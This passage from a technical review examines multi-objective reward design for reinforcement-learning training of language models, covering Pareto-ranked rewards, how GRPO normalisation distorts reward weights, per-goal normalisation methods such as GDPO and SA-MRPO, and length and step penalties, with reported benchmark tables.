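### Ranking without weights

Pareto dominance requires no weights or limits, but it leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, November 2026) bases a training method on Pareto dominance for tasks with several pass-or-fail checks, such as the tests for a program or the constraints in a prompt.

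They compared it with two common rewards. An all-pass reward pays 1 if a response passes every check and 0 otherwise, which amounts to multiplying the checks together. A pass-rate reward pays the fraction of checks passed. Take three programs, with 1 for a passed test:

- Program X: (1, 1, 0)
- Program Y: (0, 0, 1)
- Program Z: (1, 0, 0)

The all-pass reward gives all three programs zero, so the model learns nothing from them. The pass-rate reward ranks X above the others and ties Y with Z, although only Y passes the third test. Dominance shows only that X is better than Z.

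The method, POLPO, gives each response a score s, which is higher the more likely the response has become compared with a fixed reference model. A standard statistical model converts the scores into probabilities for every possible ranking. Training then raises the total probability of the rankings that agree with all the dominance comparisons. In the example, that total is

e^(s_X) / (e^(s_X) + e^(s_Z))

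Y drops out, because the checks don't say where it belongs.

The first experiment used FizzBuzz, a programming exercise in which the program prints one word for multiples of one number, a second word for multiples of another, and both words for multiples of both. A small policy, not a language model, filled in a three-branch template, and each input from 1 to 60 served as a check. In the largest version, only two of about 5.5 million possible programs were correct. In all five runs on each of three pairs of numbers, POLPO reached a 90% chance of writing a correct program after about 100,000 samples. All-pass never reached that level within 512,000 samples. Pass-rate reached it in three of five runs for two of the pairs and in one of five for the pair 3 and 11.

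For that last pair, 33 is the only input divisible by both numbers. After 153,600 programs, the pass-rate policy passed 98% of checks on average but had only a 0.03% chance of handling 33 correctly, while POLPO had a 99% chance. This is probably because a program that gets 33 right but several other inputs wrong has a low pass rate, so training on pass rate discourages it. Under dominance, such a program doesn't rank below one that fails on 33.

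With language models the differences were smaller. The table gives the percentage of responses that met every requirement:

| Test | Before training | All-pass | Pass-rate | POLPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short programs), 0.6-billion-parameter model | 30.0 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 44.7 |
| MBPP, 4-billion-parameter model | 62.4 | 66.5 | 66.6 | 67.9 |
| APPS (introductory programming problems) | 20.5 | 23.6 | 23.3 | 25.9 |
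| IFM5 (one to five instructions) | 27.1 | 56.4 | 57.1 | 61.3 |
| MulDimIF (mixed constraints) | 57.3 | 88.3 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| MathIF (maths with instructions), no thinking | 5.7 | 20.2 | 19.3 | 21.4 |
| MathIF, with thinking | 6.2 | 22.6 | 30.7 | 33.8 |

All-pass and pass-rate scored within about a point of each other except on MathIF with thinking, where pass-rate led by eight points. POLPO led in every row, but its lead over pass-rate on MBPP with the larger model was only 1.3 points, and APPS had only one training run per method. Yamashita and colleagues also ran POLPO with pass-rate rankings in place of dominance, and this version scored 67.4% on MBPP with the larger model. Most of the lead there therefore came from the new training objective, and the remaining half-point was less than the variation between runs. The dominance comparisons mattered more on IFM5, where a simpler objective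 that also used them reached 61.0%.

MathIF is the most relevant test for composite rewards because it measures correctness and instruction following together. Without thinking, the all-pass model got 31.4% of the maths right and followed every instruction in 55.7% of responses, while the POLPO model got 26.9% right and followed every instruction in 81.4%. So leaving out the weights did not remove the trade-off between the two. With thinking, however, POLPO did much better than all-pass on both.

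The method's main weakness is that it gets no training signal from a group in which no response dominates another. Such groups become more likely as the number of goals grows. If two responses each have an independent 50% chance of passing each check, one dominates the other 59% of the time with three checks, 11% with ten and 0.6% with twenty. Real checks tend to overlap, which makes dominance more common than in this calculation.

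A step cost would create a different problem. In the first section's table of four rollouts, the shorter of the two correct and compliant answers dominates the longer, and no other answer dominates another. Nothing dominates the wrong answer that took one step, because nothing else is as short. Yamashita and colleagues tested only pass-or-fail checks, and a method that never ranks a long right answer above a quick wrong one would need another rule to handle length.

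### Checking weights before training

Most developers still use weights, often without a principled way to set them. Knox and colleagues asked researchers how they had designed rewards for self-driving cars, and all eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. They propose checking the weights without any training, by finding outcomes that the weights score equally and asking whether people would also consider them equally good.

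Take a bad, a middling and a good outcome, and let G be the total reward for each. The reward makes a gamble equal to the middling outcome when the chance p of the good one satisfies

G(middling) = p · G(good) + (1 − p) · G(bad)

For driving, the three outcomes were a crash halfway, a car that stays parked and a completed trip. Knox and colleagues could calculate the totals for nine published rewards. Seven gave the crash a higher total than staying parked. Under all nine, driving would score higher than staying parked even for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

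The same check works on the invented reward from the first section, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0.3 for compliance, and deducts 0.01 per step. Ignoring compliance, a wrong guess after one step earns −0.01, while a 50-step attempt earns 0.50 if it succeeds and −0.50 if it fails. Guessing therefore has the higher expected reward whenever the 50-step attempt has less than a 49% chance of success. A developer who thinks a 20% chance is worth 50 steps would need to lower the step cost to about 0.004. For two answers of equal length, a compliant answer with a 70% chance of being right has the same expected reward as a certainly right answer that ignores the instruction. That trade-off may suit casual chat, but it hardly suits a question about drug doses.

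Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, so they can be added without arbitrary weights. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. For a language model, if a step costs a tenth of a cent and a correct answer is worth a dollar, λ should be 0.001. The price of computation is easy to look up, but the value of an answer varies from user to user.

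One objection is that a reward that weighs the goals correctly may be hard to learn from. For example, a car trained with a realistic crash penalty may learn early in training that never moving earns the most reward. Knox and colleagues answer that a developer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves. *Kimi k1.5* similarly adds its length reward later in training.

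The check also covers only the outcomes that someone thinks to ask about. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* describes a complementary test on real rollouts. Before the main training runs, the test applied several candidate bonus weights to 3,840 saved attempts, in groups of five. It counted how often each weight reversed the order of two answers of different quality, and how often it changed the sign of an advantage, which reverses the direction of the training update.

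## Training experiments on how weights take effect

Even carefully chosen weights don't reach the model unchanged, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation alters how much each term counts. Girgis and colleagues prove that adding the terms and then normalising the total is equivalent to normalising each term separately and combining the results with a different set of weights:

effective weight = written weight × (spread of the term in the group) / (spread of the total)

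The four rollouts in the first section's invented example, which took between 1 and 110 steps, show how far the two sets of weights can differ. Their total rewards had a spread (standard deviation) of 0.317.

| Term | Written weight | Spread in the group | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 0.43 | 1.37 |
| Instruction | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Steps | 0.01 | 42.8 | 1.35 |

In this group, the step cost has almost the same influence as correctness, even though the step cost is 0.01 and the correctness weight is 1. If the four rollouts had taken 40, 42, 44 and 46 steps instead, the step cost would have had only about 5% of the influence of correctness with the same weights.

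### When every rollout succeeds

The extreme case is a group in which every rollout is correct and compliant. Each reward is then 1.3 − λn, where n is the number of steps. The group mean is 1.3 − λn̄, where n̄ is the average number of steps, and the standard deviation is λ times the spread of n. The advantage is therefore

−λ(n − n̄) / (λ·σₙ) = −(n − n̄) / σₙ

and λ cancels. Four successful rollouts of 40, 45, 50 and 65 steps get advantages of +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60, whether a step costs a hundredth of a point or a millionth.

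The step cost's effective weight can change abruptly. In a group of eight compliant rollouts with a spread of 50 steps and λ = 0.0001, it is about 0.015 if one answer is wrong and 1 if all eight are right.

Groups in which all eight rollouts succeed become common as a model improves. If each rollout succeeds independently 90% of the time, all eight succeed in 43% of groups, and at 99% they do in 92%. A developer who sets a tiny λ to trim only the worst padding will therefore apply full pressure to be brief on every problem the model reliably solves.

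The same cancellation occurs when every rollout fails, provided that the step cost also applies to wrong answers. The shortest failure then gets the highest advantage, however small λ is. Under the theoretical stopping rules for a fixed step cost, a low enough λ makes a hard problem worth attempting. Under GRPO, however, a low λ does not prevent this preference for short failures until at least one rollout in the group succeeds.

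Girgis and colleagues observed this kind of distortion in training. In one experiment, an agent crossed a ten-by-ten grid to reach a goal, with separate costs for stepping on lava and for letting its battery run low. When they added the terms before normalising, the effective weights on the two costs were larger and much noisier than the specified ones. The goal and the lava also switched order of importance partway through training. The agent avoided both costs almost completely, although the limits allowed a few violations.

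Their driving experiment comes closer to testing the effect of changing the weights. They trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan routes, first with a weight of 0.25 on each of four terms. In another run, they raised the weight on staying inside the drivable area to 0.8 and cut the weight on progress, comfort and similar goals to 0.05. When they summed the terms before normalising, this change raised the share of ordinary scenes in which the car stayed inside the drivable area only from 62.5% to 64.3%. When they normalised each term before summing, it raised the share from 66.1% to 76.5%. The first method probably gained less because the progress term alone determined the normalised reward whenever the safety terms tied within a group, whatever its weight. All four results were below the model's 78.9% before this training, so neither method made fixed weights work well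 here.

### Correct answers that training discourages

GRPO makes even a correct rollout less likely if its total reward is below the group mean, as happened to the 110-step answer in the four-rollout example.

*GDEPO* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for models that write mathematical proofs, which the program Lean can check with certainty. It states that some correct rollout gets a negative advantage exactly when the correct rollouts have a lower average reward than the group. That condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the four-rollout example, one correct answer had a negative advantage even though the correct answers averaged 0.65, above the group mean of 0.56.

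A negative advantage for a correct answer is risky when the group also contains wrong answers, because the probability taken from a long correct answer can go to a short wrong one. If every answer in the group is correct, the update shifts the model from longer correct answers to shorter ones, which is the purpose of a length penalty.

The reward in *GDEPO* can score a wrong proof above a correct one. A proof earns +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong, plus a score between −1 and 1 for avoiding repetition and another for brevity, all with equal weights. A correct proof that is long and repetitive can therefore total close to −1, while a short, wrong proof without repetition can total close to +1.

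To prevent this, Yan and colleagues use correctness alone to set the sign of the advantage, and the other terms only to set its size. They rescale the weighted sum of those terms within the group to a score s between 0 and 1, then give a correct proof an advantage of s and a wrong one −(1 − s). In the four-rollout example, this rule would give the 10-step and 45-step answers advantages of +0.64 and +0.60, and the other two zero. Training would then no longer discourage the 110-step correct answer, but it would not discourage the one-step wrong answer either.

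They trained an 8-billion-parameter prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, in three ways and averaged the results over ten runs:

| Training | MiniF2F success | Average tokens on MiniF2F | MathOlympiadBench solved (of 360) | PutnamBench solved (of 644) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness only | 84.8% | 9,641 | 61 | 27 |
| GRPO, all three terms | 83.2% | 7,903 | 59 | 24 |
| All three terms, sign set by correctness | 85.3% | 9,008 | 62 | 31 |

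Adding the two extra terms under GRPO shortened the proofs but reduced the number of correct ones on every benchmark. Setting the sign of the advantage by correctness recovered them, but on MiniF2F it also undid almost two-thirds of the reduction in tokens. The differences in accuracy are small, since 1.6 points on MiniF2F is about four of its 244 problems. The comparison is also uneven, because hard problems made up 30% of the training data for the last row and 20% for the other two. The sign rule applies only to problems with a success rate below a set threshold. Above it, the method uses ordinary GRPO advantages, so a correct proof of an easier theorem can still receive a negative advantage.

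### Normalising each goal separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, criticise GRPO for discarding information about which goals a rollout met. Suppose that a model produces two rollouts per prompt and can earn one point for each of two goals. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, it gives exactly the same advantages, although the better rollout now meets both goals. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the version in the examples above.)

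Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

advantage = w₁·z₁ + w₂·z₂ + …

where z₁ is the rollout's score on the first goal, measured in standard deviations from the group mean. Totals of 0 and 1 still give ±0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give ±1.41. A last step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more goals doesn't make the updates larger. Without that step, some training runs failed.

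Normalising each reward separately doesn't always distinguish different rollouts. The plain-language summary on the conference page for *GDPO* gives the example of an accurate but verbose response and a brief but wrong one, which GRPO can score identically. With two rollouts and equal weights, GDPO also scores them identically, because the normalised differences in accuracy and brevity cancel. The paper's example with three rollouts has the same flaw. If the scores are (1, 1, 0) on one goal and (0, 0, 1) on the other, the normalised scores are opposites, so every advantage is zero.

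GDPO does separate responses that meet different goals when one goal is met less often than the other. Suppose one rollout of four is correct but long, two are short but wrong, and the last is neither correct nor short. GRPO gives each of the first three an advantage of +0.50. GDPO gives the correct one +0.63 and the short ones +0.37 each, because only one rollout was correct and two were short.

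GDPO also changes what a weight means. The weight on length becomes the advantage lost per standard deviation of length instead of the reward lost per step, so ten extra steps reduce the advantage more in a group with similar lengths than in one with varied lengths. Steps and correct answers therefore no longer trade off at a fixed rate. However, a small weight on length still has a small effect when every rollout in a group is correct, because the length term is scaled by its assigned weight instead of driving the update at full strength.

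Liu and colleagues first compared the two methods on tool calling. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on 4,000 examples, with a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. The table gives averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use:

| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
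| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The third row is the most surprising. In this test, the model never learned the format without the division by the standard deviation, which Dr. GRPO also omits. Removing that division looks like a remedy for distorted weights, since λ would then no longer cancel. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training, but a more specific cause may be the difference in score ranges. The correctness score can vary by 6 points and the format score by only 1, so groups that differ in correctness produce much larger updates than groups that differ only in format. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the updates from both kinds of group similar in size, which in this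 case gave the format term influence that its written weight did not.

The maths experiments put correctness in competition with length. Each response earned one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained two small DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 40,000 competition problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024, with the share of responses over the limit in brackets:

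| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GRPO and GDPO both cut response length drastically, and every model lost accuracy on this hard test, though less with GDPO. Across the three models and five benchmarks, GDPO had fewer over-length responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one.

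The training curves show the conflict between the two goals. In about the first 100 of the 500 steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to stay within the limit almost every time, and its accuracy fell. Accuracy then recovered and kept rising under GDPO, but under GRPO it recovered less and started to fall again after about 400 steps.

On programming problems, Liu and colleagues also tried a third reward, for code that runs without errors. Adding it to GDPO reduced the share of faulty programs on the TACO benchmark from 36.2% to 28.0%, but also reduced the share of tests passed from 48.4% to 45.1%. With all three rewards, models trained with GDPO and GRPO passed nearly the same share of tests, but those trained with GDPO wrote fewer faulty and over-length programs.

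### Changing the length weight

Liu and colleagues then tested directly whether the written weight controls behaviour. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with the weight on correctness fixed at 1 and the weight on length set to 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-length AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points, and going from 0.75 to 0.5 did not consistently increase it. The share clearly rose only at 0.25.

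Their explanation is that staying under 4,000 tokens is much easier to learn than solving competition problems, so the model learns it first at almost any weight. The exchange rate suggests a further reason. Leaving normalisation aside, a long attempt earns more than a short one only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than the length weight. That is impossible at a weight of 1, and it requires a gain of more than 50 percentage points at 0.5 and more than 25 at 0.25. Few problems benefit that much from extra length, so nearly the same behaviour earns the most reward at any weight from 0.5 to 1.

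Giving the length reward only for correct answers, or gating it, changes this calculation. A short correct answer earns 1 + w, where w is the length weight, a long correct answer earns 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing at any length. A long attempt therefore earns more on average if it multiplies the chance of success by more than 1 + w. Suppose the model solves a problem 10% of the time in a short response and 40% of the time in a long one. The long attempt is worthwhile only if w is below 0.3 with the ungated reward, but for any w below 3 with the gated reward. On an easy problem, where extra length raises the chance only from 90% to 95%, w would have to be below about 0.05 in both cases, so the gated reward still favours short responses to easy problems at most weights.

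The results for DeepSeek-R1-7B, with both weights at 1, fit this reasoning:

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME over limit | MATH accuracy | MATH over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 26.0% |
| GRPO, ungated | 50.2% | 2.1% | 94.1% | 0.5% |
| GDPO, ungated | 53.1% | 0.2% | 93.9% | 0.1% |
| GRPO, gated | 53.3% | 29.2% | 93.2% | 2.7% |
| GDPO, gated | 57.7% | 12.3% | 93.9% | 1.4% |

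With GDPO, gating raised AIME accuracy by 4.6 points, to above its level before training, but also raised the share of over-length responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. On MATH, an easier benchmark, accuracy did not change and few responses exceeded the limit. Gating worked less well with GRPO, whose responses exceeded the limit more often than GDPO's on all five benchmarks and whose accuracy improved only on AIME. The exam has 30 problems, so even GDPO's gain is between one and two more correct answers per attempt.

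Gating also made the effect of changing the weight more consistent. As Liu and colleagues lowered the gated length weight from 1 to 0.25, the share of over-length responses rose steadily on both AIME and MATH. Changing the condition for the length reward had a larger and more predictable effect than halving its weight, which matters for developers who want to favour correctness over brevity.

### Goals that are nearly met

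GDPO measures every goal in standard deviations, so it penalizes rare failures heavily. If 15 of 16 rollouts stay within the length limit, the one that exceeds it is 3.9 standard deviations below the mean on length. If half of the same rollouts are correct, a wrong answer is only one standard deviation below the mean on correctness. With equal weights, exceeding the length limit therefore counts almost four times as much as a wrong answer.

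Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, object that training therefore keeps working on goals that the model has almost achieved. Their method, SA-MRPO, multiplies each weight by

(1 − s)^γ

where s is the average score on that goal across the batch, as a fraction of the maximum, and γ sets the strength of the correction. With γ = 0.75, a format goal at 95% of its maximum keeps 11% of its weight, while a correctness goal at 50% keeps 59%. This can reverse the direction of an update. Consider a rollout that is one standard deviation above the mean on format and 0.8 below it on correctness. GDPO encourages it, and SA-MRPO discourages it for any γ above about 0.1.

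Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with a correctness reward and a length reward that was full up to 1,024 tokens and fell to zero at 2,048. These are the average scores on their test problems, over three runs per setting:

| Training | Correctness | Length reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.327 | 0.419 |
| GDPO | 0.448 | 0.997 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.25 | 0.476 | 0.986 |
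| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.966 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 0.533 | 0.923 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 1 | 0.540 | 0.899 |

Higher values of γ increased accuracy but also made responses longer. On four outside benchmarks, the setting with γ = 0.75 averaged 49.9% accuracy and 856 tokens per response, against 42.6% and 487 tokens for GDPO. The untrained model averaged 47.8% and 2,212 tokens. The comparison includes only one setting of GDPO, so a smaller fixed weight on length, or a gated length reward, might have produced much of the same gain. SAW, a rival method that adjusts weights according to how much each reward varies, reached 47.4% with 855 tokens, and the difference from SA-MRPO is about the size of the variation between training runs.

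In other tests, on Qwen2.5 models, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. Its responses exceeded the length limit more often in 10 of them, though never more than 1.7% of the time. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

The correction also assumes that a low score means room for improvement. A faulty checker that sometimes gives good responses a zero would lower a goal's score in a way the model can't fix. Wang and colleagues simulated this by setting the length reward to zero for 30% of responses. Correctness fell by 5.9 points under GDPO and by 2.1 under SA-MRPO with γ = 0.75, so the correction did more good than harm at this level of noise. These were again single runs.

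Girgis and colleagues ran another outside test of GDPO, on grade-school maths problems with rewards for correctness, format, whole-number answers and brevity. Their own method, Constrained GRPO, maximised brevity subject to targets for the other three. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO averaged 127 tokens per answer and got 76.8% right, while the same model trained with Constrained GRPO averaged 257 tokens and got 88.7% right. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both methods led to answers averaging just under 300 tokens, but accuracy was 71.2% with Constrained GRPO and 62.9% with GDPO. GDPO therefore doesn't stop a model from sacrificing correctness for brevity when the weights favour doing so.

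GDPO outperforms the alternatives in the paper that introduced it, but does worse than the new method in each of the two papers that introduced competitors. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the alternatives, and some of the baselines are plainly unequal. For example, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their GRPO run included a format reward and a penalty for drifting from the original model, which their other runs lacked. The language models in these experiments have at most 8 billion parameters, the tasks are mainly maths, code and tool calls with automatic checkers, and instruction following means little more than using the right layout. The formula for effective weights holds for a model of any size because it is algebra, but it is still unknown which remedy works best on a large model with many vague instructions.

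### Length scores relative to the group

The length reward in *Kimi k1.5* and Li and colleagues' multiplicative reward both compare each rollout with the rest of its group, so one rollout's length affects the rewards of the others. This breaks an assumption behind GRPO, because subtracting the group mean is harmless only if a rollout doesn't affect the rewards of others in its group.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what happens when it does. For a group of K rollouts, the average update follows

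(a rollout's own reward) − 1/(K − 1) × (its effect on its groupmates' rewards)

GRPO trains each rollout to score higher than the others in its group. The second part would need a plus sign for GRPO to raise the group's average reward instead. The exact result applies to versions of GRPO that subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation.

This is a serious fault for rewards that encourage variety. Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of answers that people in different countries give to survey questions. With two rollouts per question, GRPO made the model give the majority answer almost every time, and the model's squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected method that used the plus sign reduced the error to 0.08.

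Gao and colleagues' definition covers any reward that treats all the other rollouts in the group alike. Both length rewards fit it, although the paper doesn't test length rewards or list any among the affected methods. The consequences are different for length rewards, because a developer who rewards relative brevity usually wants rollouts to compete. Suppose the length score is the number of standard deviations below the group's average length. These scores always add up to zero, so shortening every rollout leaves the group's average reward unchanged, and the corrected method would apply no pressure to be brief. GRPO does apply pressure, and for scores with a constant sum the formula makes it K/(K − 1) times as strong as a rollout's own reward would, or 14% stronger in a group of eight.

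With the *Kimi k1.5* reward, which runs from +0.5 for the shortest rollout to −0.5 for the longest, the corrected method would encourage an occasional enormous answer. Four correct rollouts of 100, 110, 120 and 130 tokens have an average length score of 0. If the last one grows to 1,000 tokens, the average rises to 0.24, because the middle two are now short relative to the longest. A method that maximised the group's average would favour this change, whereas in GRPO the higher average counts against the long rollout. In Li and colleagues' reward, a long rollout also raises its groupmates' scores, by raising the average length, so GRPO again adds a little extra pressure to be brief.

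The drawback of comparing answer lengths within a group is that training keeps penalising the longest answer, however short the answers become. Under GRPO, an ordinary step cost has the same effect whenever every rollout succeeds, since λ cancels and only relative length remains. With a fixed limit, such as Liu and colleagues' 4,000 tokens, the pressure to shorten stops once every rollout is within the limit, because the length scores are then all equal.

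## Training experiments on penalties for length and tool calls

The simplest length penalty charges every token at the same rate, on every problem, for right and wrong answers alike. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Latent Thinking*, tried one on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta that they had already fine-tuned to reason through grade-school maths. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 per token. The table gives accuracy on four sets of word problems, with the average number of tokens in brackets:

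| Problems | Before training | After 30 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9% (78.4) | 41.6% (48.2) | 35.6% (29.4) |
| GSM-Hard (larger numbers) | 15.3% (97.3) | 12.2% (59.7) | 8.1% (39.5) |
| MultiArith | 97.8% (41.3) | 92.2% (27.7) | 83.9% (17.7) |
| SVAMP | 64.3% (40.1) | 60.7% (25.7) | 54.3% (16.6) |

At this rate, a 78-token answer incurs a penalty of 0.39, about two-fifths of the reward for a correct answer. The average reward on GSM8K was therefore about 0.15 before training (0.539 − 0.392) and 0.21 after 50 steps (0.356 − 0.147). Training increased the reward as specified, even though the model lost a third of its accuracy. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the same model to answer without reasoning, it got 21.2% right, which would earn about the same reward as the 50-step model.

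Gating the penalty so that it applied only to correct answers would have reversed the ranking. Assuming correct answers were of average length, the original model's reward on GSM8K would have been 0.33 and the 50-step model's 0.30.

On the two easier sets, even the reward fell over the last 20 steps. Average reward on MultiArith rose from 0.77 to 0.78 by step 30, then fell to 0.75. A likely cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When every rollout in a group succeeds, the division scales up the remaining reward differences, which come from length, and a model that is right 98% of the time produces many such groups.

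Xie and colleagues ran this experiment as a baseline for their own method and tried only one rate. At a tenth of that rate, the penalty for the same 78 tokens would have been 0.04. The result shows how badly an excessive rate can turn out, but we can't infer from it what a well-chosen rate would do.

A charge per reasoning step can also hurt, mainly on hard problems. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B with several penalties, including their own method, SWAP. They treated each stretch of about 350 tokens as a step. These are the results, again with average tokens in brackets:

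| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% (4,777) | 26.7% (12,571) | 23.5% (12,247) | 47.7% (9,775) |
| No length penalty | 85.7% (2,594) | 32.5% (8,027) | 24.3% (7,602) | 52.5% (5,726) |
| Same charge for every step | 83.7% (1,276) | 25.2% (3,264) | 20.6% (2,702) | 49.1% (2,250) |
| Excess length charged evenly | 86.4% (2,064) | 32.9% (6,568) | 25.4% (6,163) | 53.4% (4,676) |
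| Excess length charged mostly to unhelpful steps (SWAP) | 86.5% (1,597) | 33.9% (4,915) | 23.3% (4,627) | 53.4% (3,486) |

With the same penalty for every step, accuracy was 7.3 points lower on AIME 2024 than without a length penalty, 3.7 points lower on AIME 2025, and only 2 points lower on MATH-500. A developer who compared the third row with the first could easily miss this loss, because the average still rose by 1.4 points, compared with 4.8 points after training without a length penalty.

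### Comparing an answer with its usual length

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, charge only correct answers, and only relative to how long the model usually takes on the same problem:

R = C · [1 − α·σ((n − mean) / sd)]

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and n is the answer's length. The mean and standard deviation (sd) are taken over the correct answers to the same problem, and σ is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. With α = 0.4, a correct answer of average length earns 0.80, one that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.89, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.71. No correct answer earns less than 0.60, so even a long correct answer earns more than any wrong one. Because length is compared only within a problem, one that usually takes 10,000 tokens carries no higher penalty than one that takes 500.

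Arora and Zanette trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 models for 100 steps on 3,200 problems. With α = 0.1, the larger model's answers on MATH shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by one percentage point. With α = 0.2, its AIME answers shrank from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by two points. Answers also became shorter at α = 0, so that run is the fairer baseline. Compared with it, α = 0.2 saved 77% of tokens on the easy problems in GSM8K but only 22% on the hard ones in AIME. At α = 0.4 accuracy fell further, which Arora and Zanette attribute to answers shrinking too fast for the model to adapt.

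They also prove that the policy with the highest penalised reward is as accurate as the most accurate policy, provided the model can learn to answer every problem correctly. That condition fails if the model can only improve its chances of answering some problems correctly, and on those problems α still determines how much extra reasoning lowers the reward.

These results depend on how the advantages are computed. Arora and Zanette subtract the average reward of the other rollouts but don't divide by the standard deviation. When they added the division, length fell rapidly and accuracy fell sharply with it. They attribute this to the division cancelling α out of the advantages when every rollout is correct, as described in the previous section.

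### Accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) mapped the whole relationship between length and accuracy, whereas most papers on length penalties examine how much accuracy drops when answers get shorter. They trained three models of up to 4 billion parameters with different penalties at many strengths, and kept the rest of the setup as constant as they could. They then plotted the accuracy of the policy from each run against its average output length.

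On many tests, accuracy rose with length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. The clearest case is Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best run with a penalty reached 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the run without one reached 19.5% with over 12,000. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B also did best at an intermediate length on all four maths tests and on two programming tests.

The pattern had exceptions. For Qwen3-1.7B, the run without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised one. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the maths tests, accuracy rose consistently with response length for both Qwen3 models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for the smaller and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the larger. Nohara and colleagues suggest that even the runs with the longest responses had not reached peak accuracy on this test.

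In theory, a step cost always moves a model to a point before its accuracy peak. The Qwen3-4B-Base result is compatible with this because training on correctness alone had pushed the model past the peak, and a moderate penalty brought it back. Every policy answered the same problems, so the result cannot come from easy problems finishing early and leaving only hard ones, which explained some earlier findings. Nohara and colleagues also checked whether the evaluation limit of 32,000 tokens was cutting off long answers, but the pattern remained when they doubled the limit. It also remained when they compared the policies after equal computing time, which gave the runs with short answers more training steps.

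To explain the fall at long lengths, they separated the model's most common answer from the scatter around it. Suppose a test has two problems and each policy answers each problem ten times. A policy with short reasoning gets the first problem right nine times. On the second, it gives the same wrong answer six times and the right answer twice. It is right 55% of the time, and its most common answer is right on one of the two problems. A policy with long reasoning gets the first problem right six times and the second four times, and its wrong answers are all different. It is right 50% of the time, but its most common answer is right on both problems.

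This is roughly what happened in training. The share of problems on which the most common answer was right kept rising with length, even where ordinary accuracy had levelled off or begun to fall. Scatter, the share of responses whose answer differs from the most common one, also grew at long lengths, as in the invented example, where it doubles from 25% to 50%. For most of the models, scatter was also high at very short lengths, because responses had not yet converged on one answer, and it was lowest near the length with the best accuracy.

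The best length therefore depends on how a developer uses the model. A developer who takes a majority vote over many responses can benefit from longer reasoning even when it makes each response less reliable, but shorter responses allow more votes for the same number of tokens.

### Varying the charge

If one rate can't suit every problem, the rate can follow difficulty. ALP, from Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, uses

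R = C − β·n·max(s, 1/K)

where s is the share of the K rollouts on a problem that succeed. A problem that the model always solves carries the full rate β, and one that it solves a quarter of the time carries a quarter of it. *PACE* justifies a similar rule from theory.

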